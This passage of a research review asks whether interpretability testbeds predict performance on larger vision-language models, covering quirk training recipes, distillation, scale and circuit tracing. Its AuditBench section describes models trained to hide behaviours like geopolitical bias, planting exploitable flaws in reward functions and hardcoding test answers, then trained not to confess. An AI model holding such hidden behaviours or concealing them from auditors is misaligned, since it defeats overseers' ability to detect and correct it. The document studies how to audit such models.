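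The recipes still produced very different results. One OLMo model was trained on submarines from transcripts alone, and another by integrated training. When the logit lens was applied to the final layer, words related to the quirk received 69% of the probability in the first model and 3% in the second, even though the second mentioned submarines slightly more often (in 80.5% of relevant answers, against 75.2%). With oracles and steering, integrated models had the lowest or second-lowest score for essentially every quirk and base model. Their average oracle accuracy was 10.8%, compared with 41.1% for all trained models.

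When the researchers kept the recipe the same but rebuilt the submarine models with synthetic examples instead of rewritten existing ones, the quirk was generally harder to read. Shuffling the order of the data made little difference, so the gaps between recipes are probably not due to chance in training. However, they were able to repeat this check only for the cake quirk, which most methods read poorly anyway.

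### Students that learn from another model's answers

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 students on answers from teachers with quirks. Each student had a different base model from its teacher, because models that share a base can pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits. They again matched expression rates, this time between student and teacher.

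The students were much harder to read. Oracle accuracy averaged 16.3% for students of trained teachers, against 41.1% for models trained directly. Accuracy on the students also depended on how the teacher had been trained. It was 28.9% when the teacher had learned from transcripts, 21.7% when it had learned from documents and 5.6% when it had learned from preference pairs. The last figure is lower than the 10.8% for integrated models, and distillation takes far less compute than repeating a stage of a model's development.

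A possible reason is that the original quirk data have an unnatural style. A student is trained on the quirk only in its teacher's usual style, so methods may have less to detect. Szablewski and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and did not isolate which feature of the data is responsible. It would fit the overfitting account, since a model could represent an unusual style all the time if every example shared it.

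A model can be harder to interpret without being more realistic. Integrated training resembles how a quirk might arise during a developer's own preference training, but distillation is less realistic because few ordinary models learn a quirk from another model deliberately trained to have it. The distilled students are therefore better evidence that existing methods are fragile than that ordinary behaviours are equally hard to find.

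### Two conflicting results on mixing

The studies disagree about the effect of mixing unrelated data into training. Minder and colleagues found that even a small amount reliably weakened the trace. Szablewski and colleagues mixed in an equal amount and compared oracle accuracy in eight pairs of OLMo models. Accuracy fell substantially in two pairs, rose substantially in two and barely changed in four. Among the distilled students, mixing lowered accuracy by 17.4 points on average when the teacher had learned from transcripts and raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had learned from documents.

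Different controls may explain part of this. Minder and colleagues kept the number of false-fact documents fixed and let the behaviour weaken. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the behaviour was equally strong, which sometimes took much more training. Their OLMo cake model trained on preference pairs used 2,688 examples without mixing and 13,504 with it. That extra training could have restored whatever the mixing removed.

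The OLMo cake models trained on documents also had much less narrow data, with fewer than 1,500 examples compared with 40,000 documents in the earlier study. Minder and colleagues had found that fewer documents leave a weaker trace, so there may have been less for mixing to remove. About 36% of the main dataset that Szablewski and colleagues used for mixing was duplicates, which made it less varied than they had intended. No experiment separates these explanations. For now, mixing in unrelated data is not enough by itself to show that a testbed is realistic.

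### From rankings of recipes to rankings of methods

*The Model Organism Lottery* mainly ranks training recipes by how easily interpretability methods can detect the resulting model's quirk. These rankings change with the quirk and the base model. For instance, the order of the recipes was similar in OLMo and Gemma for Italian food but quite different for the cake facts. The study doesn't directly rank oracles against steering or the logit lens. It scores oracles by accuracy, steering on a scale from 1 to 5 and the two lenses by probability, so we can't tell from these scores which method did best.

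Still, the results give some reason to doubt the ranking claim. The integrated model that favours Italian food was among the hardest to read with oracles and steering, but not with the logit lens. If methods respond differently to the same change in training recipe, their ranking can change.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test because it scores every tool in the same way. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a text-only model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and inserting exploitable flaws when writing reward functions for training other models. There are four versions of each behaviour because the model learned it from either transcripts or synthetic documents, and was then trained not to confess it in one of two ways. The milder method (SFT) shows the model only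 good answers that don't reveal the behaviour. The stronger method (KTO) also penalises answers that confess.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess described the hidden behaviour. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one other tool. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs across all the models.

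The next table shows how much the five white-box tools, which read or alter activations, changed the success rate on average.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Milder training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Less than 1 point either way | −3.8 points |

Tools that look inside the model helped the agent on the models in the top left cell. On the models with stronger training, the agent did better without these tools, even though the base model and the 14 behaviours were the same. The tool with the best overall score makes the model continue many pieces of raw text and doesn't look inside it. It reached 86.6% on the easiest group but made little difference on the hardest, where no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points and nine of the 12 did worse than chat. A ranking that holds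 for one training recipe can therefore fail to hold for another, although differences of three or four points are small enough to treat with caution.

Some of this may be due to the agent rather than the tools. For a model that cheats on programming tests by hardcoding the answers, the SAE tool correctly pointed to features about input and output formats in programming problems. The agent followed up with generic questions about puzzles and code, and never found the behaviour. The score therefore depends on both the tool and the agent, and the tools might rank differently with a more capable agent.

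Sheshadri and colleagues also did not match the strength of the behaviours across recipes. That doesn't affect a comparison of two tools on the same models, but it could explain some of the difference in difficulty between the groups. They also warn that all 56 models may be easier to audit than models whose problems emerged more diffusely, because fine-tuning explicitly added the behaviours.

### What carries over to a vision-language model

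Small model size alone can't account for these results. The models in *The Model Organism Lottery* have about a billion parameters and benign quirks, but Minder and colleagues found traces in models of up to 32 billion, and AuditBench's models have 70 billion parameters and concerning behaviours. All of these organisms process only text, which is a larger difference from frontier vision-language models.

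Minder and colleagues tried their procedure on three versions of the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which other researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions about biomedical, food or satellite images. The trace was almost absent, though steering still showed a little of it. Even so, an agent that saw only the readings did clearly better than one that could ask 50 questions without them. When the agent with the readings could also ask five questions, its advantage disappeared. It couldn't send images, so it often described a picture in words and asked the models to describe it back. Simply asking "Tell me about this image" with no image attached would have worked better, because the original model typically refused, while the fine-tuned ones often described something from their own subject.

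This is only weak evidence that VLMs are less prone to such traces. The fine-tuning data were much more varied than the other organisms' data, which could explain the faint trace even if the images had no effect. These models had also learned a broad subject rather than a planted rule with a known cue. A fairer comparison would fine-tune a VLM and a text-only model on equally narrow data and match how strongly they show the behaviour.

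What to expect depends on which part of the VLM the researchers train:

- **The language model.** The argument carries over most directly here, because this part works in the same way as the models above. If every training example shares a subject, the model can lower its loss by representing that subject constantly, whether or not there is an image.
- **The projector.** Text doesn't pass through the projector. If researchers train nothing else, the original and the fine-tuned model behave identically on text alone, and every activation difference is exactly zero. Any trace would have to appear at the visual tokens or at positions that read from them, so a test would need unrelated images.
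- **The vision encoder.** Text also bypasses the encoder, so the same problem arises. In addition, an encoder usually has no output vocabulary, so the logit lens can't turn its activations into words directly. Whether narrow training leaves a uniform trace there, and whether a method could read it, needs testing.

A trace might also reveal more about a visual cue's surroundings than about the cue itself. In the radiology test by Hasić and colleagues, few of the X-rays had the planted hospital marker. Under the overfitting account, fine-tuning a whole VLM on such data would produce a constant representation of chest X-rays, which all the examples share, but not of the marker. A method could then identify the subject of the training data but miss the planted cue.

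Input attribution, which produces heat maps, doesn't usually compare a model with an earlier version, so this kind of trace gives it no obvious advantage. But the strength of the planted behaviour still matters, and Hasić and colleagues partly controlled for it by scoring only the inputs where the prediction had followed the cue.

Many methods also need an original model to compare with, which is a further obstacle for a frontier VLM. The methods in *The Model Organism Lottery* generally did better when they had one. Oracle accuracy on the Italian-food models differed widely between recipes with the original model, but was roughly the same for every recipe without it. An auditor of a frontier VLM will rarely have a second version that lacks only the behaviour in question. A score that depends on such a comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the method would do on that VLM, even if the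 auditor could inspect its weights.

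## What changes when the model is larger

Even if the training recipe is realistic, a method that finds a mechanism in a small network may miss the same mechanism in a large one. The large network has more components to search and more concepts represented in each layer. When a researcher disables one component, others may perform its function. Exact tests also require so much computation that researchers replace most of them with estimates.

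### More places to look

Suppose a researcher wants to know which attention heads, at which sequence positions, help carry the kettle's colour to the answer. A toy transformer with 4 layers, 4 heads per layer and 20 positions has 320 head-position pairs to check.

Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM from Alibaba, has over a million pairs of attention head and token position when given one photograph and a short prompt. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says its language model comes from the Qwen3 family, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 36 layers with 32 heads each for the 8B version. A formula in *VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark for VLMs, gives 1,024 visual tokens for a photograph of 1024 × 1024 pixels. With a prompt of 76 text tokens, the sequence has 1,100 positions, so there are 36 × 32 × 1,100 = 1,267,200 pairs.

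Suppose 10 pairs matter in each model, and a method finds all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that matter.

| | Toy transformer | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Head-position pairs | 320 | 1,267,200 |
| Relevant pairs, all found | 10 | 10 |
| Irrelevant pairs flagged | about 3 | about 12,672 |
| Precision | 76% | 0.08% |

The method has the same error rates on both models, but it produces a usable list only for the toy model. AUROC, a common score for circuit discovery, doesn't reflect this difference. It is the probability that a method ranks a random relevant component above a random irrelevant one, and here it is at least 0.99 for both models. To reach 76% precision on the VLM, the method would have to flag no more than about one in 400,000 irrelevant pairs. A high AUROC on a small testbed therefore doesn't show whether the output will be useful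 at scale.

The example assumes that the number of relevant pairs stays at 10. If it grew in proportion to the total, there would be 39,600 relevant pairs and precision would stay at 76%, though few people could make sense of a circuit that large. Searching over whole heads would also raise precision, because the VLM has only 1,152 of them. If 10 heads mattered, precision would be about 47%, but the result would no longer show where in the image or text they act.

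The gap between AUROC and average precision already appears in small models. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched for eight known attention heads among 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, a text-only model. Their method reached an AUROC of 0.941, but its average precision, which rewards placing relevant heads at the very top of the ranking, was 0.557. AtP\*, a gradient-based method, had an AUROC of 0.665 and an average precision of 0.098.

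Parameter count is a poor guide to the number of attention heads. According to the configurations in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the language model in Gemma 3 4B has 272 heads, while the one in the similarly sized InternVL3.5-4B has 1,152. Newer VLMs also contain other kinds of layer. Only 16 of the 64 language-model layers in Qwen3.8-27B use full attention, according to *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026). The other 48 use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing every pair of positions. A testbed built only from full-attention heads provides no evidence about how a method handles those layers.

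### More concepts in each layer

A VLM has to represent many more concepts than a network that only compares brackets, from kettles and planets to grammar, so superposition is harder to avoid. One hope was that larger models would have enough neurons for each one to have a clearer function.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether scale makes units easier to understand, using nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. With natural images, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither larger models nor larger training sets improved the score, and the newest architectures scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet,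 the oldest. The result doesn't support the idea that scale alone makes models easier to interpret, but these models are far smaller than current VLMs, and the test measures whether people can understand a unit, not whether an explanation is faithful.

SAEs and transcoders are supposed to separate the overlapping features, but they need very large dictionaries. The transcoders in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* have about 5.6 million features across the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis et al., 2026) used 40,960 features per layer on the same model and tested how specific they were on 10,000 captioned photographs. Only four features in a layer responded to a single distinct token, while 51.4% responded to 21 to 100 distinct tokens.

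That test is harsh, since one feature could reasonably respond to "kettle", "teapot" and "jug". But 45 features responded to all 2,413 tokens, and it's hard to see what single concept any of them could stand for. Tracr's compiled networks don't have this problem because each variable has its own directions.

### Backup components

Gong and colleagues illustrate how disabling part of a model can understate that part's importance when other parts compensate. They used the name-picking circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three main heads write the correct name to the output. Disabling all three reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution.

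A researcher who disabled the main heads and looked at the answer would conclude that they barely matter. Disabling the backup heads one at a time in the intact model would be just as misleading. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement made separately on each component of the intact model. Their method therefore measures the effect of disabling each candidate twice:

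score = (effect once the main heads are gone) − (effect in the intact model)

A backup scores highly because its effect grows when the main heads are removed. A component that matters equally with and without them scores zero, as does an irrelevant one. The method works only if the researcher already knows the main heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, AUROC for the backups fell to about 0.40, which is worse than chance. For an unfamiliar behaviour in a large VLM, finding the main heads is much of the problem.

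*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes the idea that dormant heads become active when the main heads are disabled. It presents evidence that the opposing heads are already coupled to the main heads in the intact model, so disabling the main heads changes an existing balance. The two accounts describe the circuit differently, but under both, the effect of disabling one component can understate its importance.

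Compensation does not require a huge model. It occurs in GPT-2 small, which has only 124 million parameters, and earlier research found it between layers in Chinchilla 7B, another text-only model. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar effect in a vision model, where the compensation depended on what the disabled block computed, not just on the size of the disturbance. The main contrast is with planted circuits such as InterpBench's name-picking network, where swapping a single component is usually enough to change the output. Such circuits are much easier to analyze with methods that test components one by one. A VLM may also have redundancy between its image and text routes, which text-only testbeds cannot contain.

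### Estimates in place of exact patching

Exact activation patching requires a separate run of the model for each pair of component and prompt. At ten runs a second, an optimistic assumption, patching all 1,267,200 pairs for one question about the kettle would take about 35 hours.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass. Let M be the score of the answer, a the component's activation and δ the change that patching would make to it. The method multiplies δ by the gradient of M, which assumes that the score changes in a straight line:

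- exact effect: M(a + δ) − M(a)
- estimate: ∇M · δ
- main part of the error: ½ δᵀHδ, where H describes how the gradient itself changes

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that this curvature comes mostly from the layers after the component, not from the component itself. In their measurements on text-only models, there is no trend toward larger errors with more layers, although the source of the curvature might suggest one. The next table is taken from these measurements. Each figure is the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

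| Text-only model | Picking the right name | Recalling a fact | Comparing two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 18.1 | – | 44.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 68.7 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 41.6 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 51.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 53.2 | 19.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | 60.8 | – |

Attribution patching's error depends more on the task than on the model's size. On names, the error stays between 15% and 22% across models that differ in size by a factor of about 65. Within Llama-3.1-8B, it ranges from about 20% on names and numbers to 53% on facts. A testbed that plants a mechanism for only one easy task could therefore make attribution patching look dependable at any model size.

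Errors like these can change which components are included in a circuit. One GPT-2 head ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 by attribution patching would leave it out.

Correcting the errors takes more compute on larger models. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between a and a + δ, would take about 25 GPU-days per task on a model with 8 billion parameters. Zhang and Wang's correction calculates the ½ δᵀHδ term directly, in 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours. A five-step version reduced Llama's error on names from 19.8% to 3.5%, but its error on facts only from 53.2% to 48.7%. Another option is to measure the worst components exactly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components account for 80% of the error on GPT-2, so this method would need little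 compute on larger models if their errors were equally concentrated.

Zhang and Wang changed a single token in each of their experiments and left changes to multiple tokens for future work. Replacing a red kettle with a blue one in an image changes many visual tokens at once.

### Tracing a circuit through a VLM

Circuit tracing with transcoders avoids patching every component. The procedure in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* has five steps:

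1. Train a transcoder for each of Gemma's 34 MLPs, using only the 48 most active features at each position. Putting the transcoders in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model.
2. Run the replacement model on one image and prompt, then freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they took. Around that input, the contributions of earlier features now simply add up.
3. Draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the input tokens (visual and text), the active features and the likeliest output tokens. Extra nodes stand for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce.
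4. Prune the graph by keeping the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence, and the most influential edges until they account for 98%. Usually fewer than 2,000 features remain.
5. Have people examine the images and texts that activate each feature most, then merge features with similar functions. The edge between two merged nodes is the sum of the edges between their members.

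The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × d(s)ᵀ J e(t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation, d(s) is the direction it writes in, and e(t) is the direction the target reads. J describes how the frozen network carries a signal from the source to the target. Suppose a feature for red patches has an activation of 3, and the rest of the formula comes to 0.4. The feature then contributes 1.2 to a later feature for "red kettle". If all other sources contribute a total of 0.5, the later feature's input is 1.7, and the graph attributes about 70% of it to the red-patch feature.

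Freezing attention makes the arithmetic exact but leaves out part of the explanation. The graph can show that colour information reached the last position, but not why attention moved it from the kettle rather than the curtains. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) list the same limitation for *CLT-Forge*, a software library for tracing text-only models.

### The evidence from Gemma 3 4B

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* trained its transcoders on 144,000 text samples, 144,000 captioned images and 72,000 questions about images. Training took about 60 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Computing one graph for a simple question takes 20 minutes, but collecting the examples needed to interpret its roughly 1,000 features takes another 20 GPU-hours. Images take a lot of compute because each produces 256 visual tokens, which together may reveal no more about a feature than one word does.

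The researchers' main check was to intervene on the model's features as it completed "This is the planet" for a picture of Mars. They suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those found in a matching circuit for Earth, and both the later features and the output changed to concepts related to Earth.

This is good evidence that the features control the replacement model, but weaker evidence about Gemma, because every intervention ran on the replacement model and the researchers judged the changes by eye. They acknowledge that the human labour involved makes quantitative evaluation difficult and that they studied only one VLM. They often found near-duplicate visual features, and the attention maps they used to interpret visual features sometimes failed to pick out the relevant part of the image.

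Damianos and colleagues trained the transcoders on 500 million tokens and measured how well they imitated the MLPs. On average, the transcoders missed 4.9% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs, about the same as the 4.8% that SAEs missed.

They then intervened on the images themselves, removing up to ten of the patches that each method ranked highest for nouns and adjectives in captions of Flickr30K photographs. Removing the transcoder's patches reduced the word's probability more than removing the SAE's. They support this with individual images and don't report an average over the dataset, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

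As a control, they paired questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" with irrelevant photographs. Removing the top patches made almost no difference, but removing any other patches would have had just as little effect if the model ignored the photograph, so this result is weak evidence about the transcoders. The traced graphs contained few connections from the image to the answer, which is more informative.

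Damianos and colleagues also tried to predict hallucinations from the shape of the graph, using 100 answers that GPT-5 labelled as hallucinated and 50 that it labelled as correct. A classifier using five measurements, such as how far apart connected tokens were, reached an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.55 for a random baseline. They call the result preliminary and note the small samples, the single model and possible gaps in their training data. A weak correlation with hallucination doesn't establish that individual graphs are faithful.

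A small error in each layer doesn't guarantee an accurate graph either. Draye and colleagues describe reconstruction error as a proxy for the replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the output passes through named features rather than error nodes. Their transcoders for two text-only models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, scored about 0.8, leaving roughly a fifth of the influence unexplained.

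Draye and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which one feature can write to every later layer. This could reduce the near-duplicates seen in Gemma, but the number of decoders grows with the square of the depth. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and needs 136 decoders, while Gemma's 34 layers would need 595. The Llama run took 17 hours on eight H100s, and its training activations would have filled about 20 terabytes without compression. As far as Draye and colleagues know, theirs was the first open-source implementation to train cross-layer transcoders on a language model of that size.

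### What outsiders can inspect

Anyone with enough hardware can run these methods on an open-weight VLM. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLM-Lens, a toolkit that records the output of any layer in 16 base VLMs and more than 30 variants. They found that earlier VLM toolkits each supported only one model. Open-weight models that process images now include Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, both several times larger than the model in the two tracing studies. Damianos and colleagues name models of 27 billion parameters or more as a next step, so a lack of open weights didn't limit their study to 4 billion.

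Outsiders usually get only the outputs of the leading closed models. They can change the image or question and see how the answer changes, and they can run CMA where the developer provides answer probabilities. Only the developers can patch a head, train a transcoder or check a proposed circuit. Anthropic introduced cross-layer transcoders, for example, but Draye and colleagues point out that laboratories such as Anthropic do not release their training frameworks. Outsiders can read a laboratory's account of its own model but can't repeat the experiments.

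### Mechanisms that recur across sizes

Size would matter less if large models reused the mechanisms of small ones and interpretability methods found them equally well in both. There is some evidence of reuse. Results from Huang and colleagues' two-layer networks correctly predicted which of two types of attention head would matter more in the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Gong and colleagues looked for backup induction heads in eight text-only models besides GPT-2. In all eight, adding the heads their method selected improved the circuit more than adding random heads did. It improved the circuit more than adding the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

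Transcoder findings have also partly carried over between image generators. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced circuits in FLUX.1[schnell] and found that influence shifts from the text to the image during generation. The same pattern appeared in the closely related FLUX.1[dev]. In SD3.5-medium, the shift went in the same direction but with different timing, and interventions meant to correct an object's colour destroyed a third of the objects.

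A mechanism found in a toy network can be harder to find in a larger model, even if it works the same way in both. If two heads implement it in Qwen3-VL-8B, a method could still mistakenly flag any of over a thousand other heads. Results can also differ between models of similar size. Sheta and colleagues trained probes to answer questions about generated scenes from the activations of several VLMs. The probes were almost perfect on many question types for a 7B Qwen model, but only slightly better than a control with shuffled labels for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

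For larger models, the evidence supports the ranking claim better than the absolute claim. Zhang and Wang tested four methods on small and larger text-only models: attribution patching, one-step and five-step versions of their correction to it, and GIM, another gradient-based method. In 11 of the 13 model-task pairs with complete results, the methods ranked in the same order, with the five-step correction first and GIM last. These 11 pairs include all four with models of 8 or 9 billion parameters.

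Both exceptions are small models. On Pythia-410M's name task, the one-step correction had an error of 47.5%, the worst of the four methods, yet it came second on every task with the larger models. A researcher who tested only on Pythia-410M would have rejected a good method. The comparison covers closely related methods and scores them by agreement with exact patching. It supports applying a ranking from small text-only models to somewhat larger ones, but it includes no planted mechanisms or images.

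## Mechanisms spread across image and text processing

Suppose the kitchen photograph comes with the caption "A red kettle on the stove". A VLM could now take the kettle's colour from the image, from the caption or from both. A testbed that plants only one route to the answer gives an advantage to methods that assume there is only one.

### A worked example with two routes

Researchers could plant any of three mechanisms in a model that scores "red" for an image and its caption. Let a be the evidence for "red" in the image and b the evidence in the caption, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. The score could be a alone, so that the caption has no effect; max(a, b), so that either source is enough; or a × b, so that both are required.

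Removal scores an input by how far the output falls when that input is deleted. The Shapley value scores an input by how much the output rises when it is added, averaged over the possible orders of adding the inputs. Under max(a, b), the image raises the output by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Under a × b, it raises the output by 0 if it is added first and by 1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is also 0.5.

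| Planted mechanism | Removal (image, text) | Shapley value (image, text) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| max(a, b) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |
| a × b | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | +1 |

Suppose the testbed's answer key gives 1 to every input that the planted mechanism uses and 0 to any other, and a method's error is its average distance from the key. If the planted mechanism is a alone, removal and the Shapley value both have an error of 0. If it is max(a, b), removal has an error of 1 and the Shapley value has an error of 0.5, so the Shapley value is more accurate. If it is a × b, removal has an error of 0 and is more accurate. The ranking also depends on the answer key. If the key instead divided a total credit of 1 equally between the inputs used, the Shapley value would have an error of 0 in all three cases.

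Neither score identifies the mechanism by itself. Shapley values are the same for max(a, b) and a × b. Removal scores separate those two, but they don't distinguish max(a, b) from a model that ignores both inputs (both score 0 and 0), or a × b from a model that adds a and b (both score 1 and 1). The two scores together distinguish all four cases.

The last column shows another approach, which is to calculate the interaction between the inputs. This is the output with both inputs, minus the output with the image alone, minus the output with the text alone, plus the output with neither. It is negative when the inputs can replace each other and positive when both are required. *MSCR* (2026) uses a related measure, Global InterSHAP, which separates each modality's own effect from the interaction. It gives the interaction's share of the model's behaviour as a percentage, so it shows how much the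 modalities interact but not whether the interaction is positive or negative.

Some attribution methods leave out the interaction between image and text. MM-SHAP, which *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) extended to VLMs that generate text, separately sums the absolute Shapley values of the image tokens and the text tokens and reports each sum as a share of the total. It would return 50% image and 50% text for both max(a, b) and a × b.

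### The same problem inside the model

Activation patching has the same difficulty. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares two directions of patching on small logical circuits. Noising copies activations from an altered input into the normal run to test whether the output gets worse. Denoising copies normal activations into the altered run to test whether the output recovers. In an OR circuit, where either component is enough, noising one component leaves the output unchanged, while denoising either one restores it. In an AND circuit, where both are needed, the results are reversed.

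*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), which studies text-only models, proves that noising can't recover a complete OR gate and points out that most circuit-discovery methods rely on noising. It also proves that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness needs only one connection from each OR gate. A method could therefore return the image route and get a perfect faithfulness score while leaving out the caption route.

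*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) distinguishes preemption from overdetermination, in which both causes act at once. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a case of preemption. Because redundancy is common in neural networks, ablation probably misses far more components than researchers expect, though nobody knows how many.

### Where a VLM keeps the order of objects

Two routes also exist in real VLMs. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied how VLMs determine whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another. Both routes they found start from the image, but one produces the objects' spatial order in the vision encoder and the other produces it in the language model.

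The images show three items in a row or column, and the question asks about a neighbour of the middle one, such as the colour of the square to its left. Three synthetic settings use coloured squares, coloured shapes or pictures of objects. A fourth uses 1,074 composites of real photographs. The five VLMs are Qwen2-VL-2B, Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and Pixtral-12B. For each setting, the researchers used 100 pairs of a normal image and a counterfactual one, but only 50 for Pixtral because it answered too few questions correctly.

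The researchers first copied the vector at the last token position from the counterfactual run into the normal run. Suppose the correct answer is the first square, red, in the normal image and the third square, black, in the counterfactual. In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying before layer 20 left the answer red. Copying at layers 20 to 22 changed the answer to the colour of the *third square in the normal image*, and copying at later layers changed it to black. The model therefore works out which position it needs before it looks up the colour.

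To find where the order comes from, Cui and colleagues trained probes on the visual tokens of the objects in 90 images. The probes were nearly perfect on 30 new images, and they also worked on background tokens. For example, they classified tokens in a strip above and below the left-hand square as "left".

They then tested by intervention whether the model uses the strips. They swapped the left and right strips using a counterfactual image, chosen so that the colours stayed in place and only the order information changed. The answer switched to the square on the other side. Swapping only the squares' own tokens did not reliably change the answer.

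They then removed the encoder's order information by replacing each object's tokens with tokens from an image of that object alone in the middle, and the background tokens with those from an empty image. The table shows accuracy before and after this change. Guessing among the three items would score 33%.

| Model | Squares | Shapes | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% → 60% | 100% → 62% | 100% → 43% |
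| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% → 62% | 100% → 51% | 96% → 19% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98% → 57% | 99% → 64% | 99% → 54% |
| Pixtral-12B | 55% → 41% | 55% → 78% | 63% → 42% |

Most models still did better than guessing. When the researchers repeated the exchange in this condition, moving only the squares' own tokens did change Qwen2-VL-7B's answer, in layers 11 to 20. The language model had rebuilt the order in the objects' own tokens. This second mechanism is only a partial backup, since Qwen2-VL-2B fell to 19% on pictures of objects.

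In Pixtral, by contrast, the strips had no effect until layers 8 to 17 of the language model, the same layers where exchanging the squares alone worked after the removal. Cui and colleagues conclude that Pixtral's language model seems to build the order itself, with little contribution from the vision encoder. Changing the projector's output had no effect in Qwen3-VL-8B either, but there the reason is that the model also feeds features from its encoder directly into the first layers of the language model. A method that examined only the projector's output would miss those features.

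The strips probably come from how the encoder represents position. Gemma's encoder adds a position vector to every patch at the start, and the strips are present from its first layer. Qwen2-VL's encoder brings in position through attention, and its strips form over the first five to ten layers. Whether a testbed has strips can therefore depend on a design choice unrelated to the planted rule.

### What an object mask would reward

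A testbed builder who planted a rule about the left-hand square would naturally draw the ground-truth mask around that square. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the image has 12 × 12 = 144 visual tokens. The square covers four, and the strip is four tokens wide, so it has 48 tokens if it runs the full height of the image. A method that highlighted those 48 tokens would overlap with the mask by 4/48, or about 8%. A method that highlighted only the square would score 100%, even though exchanging those four tokens does not reliably change the answer. The testbed would therefore count the real mechanism as an error and rank the two methods in the wrong order.

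This applies to order but not necessarily to the square's colour, which may well be stored in the square's own tokens. The mask would then be right for the colour but wrong for the position. Cui and colleagues also exchanged whole strips, so some tokens in a strip may be unnecessary. The problem is smaller for heat maps over raw pixels, because a blank patch of background may contain no information about the square until the encoder has processed it.

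### The test on COCO photographs

Exchanging strips requires two images that differ in exactly one respect. Ordinary photographs don't come in such pairs, so for natural scenes Cui and colleagues strengthened the order information instead. They added the probes' directions, multiplied by a strength α, to every visual token and checked whether wrong answers became right. They selected 2,687 images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, but the results for the two main models come from 440 items. They asked each question twice, with the options reversed the second time, and counted it as correct only if both answers were right, so guessing would score 25%.

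| | Qwen2-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, best α for each item | 54.5% | 40.2% |
| The same with random directions | 13.1% | 9.6% |
| Errors corrected, one α for all items | 42.6% | 26.8% |
| Accuracy without the intervention | 60.0% | 52.7% |
| Accuracy with α = 6, all items asked again | 70.9% | 53.6% |

The intervention corrects up to 55% of errors, but this figure is an upper bound because choosing the best α for each item requires knowing the right answer. When the researchers chose α using some errors and tested it on others, the intervention corrected 32% to 38% of Qwen's errors and 22% to 29% of Gemma's, on test sets of 21 to 41 errors. The intervention also made some correct answers wrong. At α = 6, Gemma's overall accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

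For Qwen2-VL-2B, this is good evidence that the order directions found on correctly answered photographs can control other answers, but weaker evidence that the model normally relies on them. With one α for all items, the intervention also corrected 12 of Pixtral's 44 errors, even though Pixtral's encoder had seemed to contribute little to the order of objects in the synthetic images. Either Pixtral handles photographs differently, or adding a strong signal can help a model that doesn't usually depend on it.

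### Finding an object through its position

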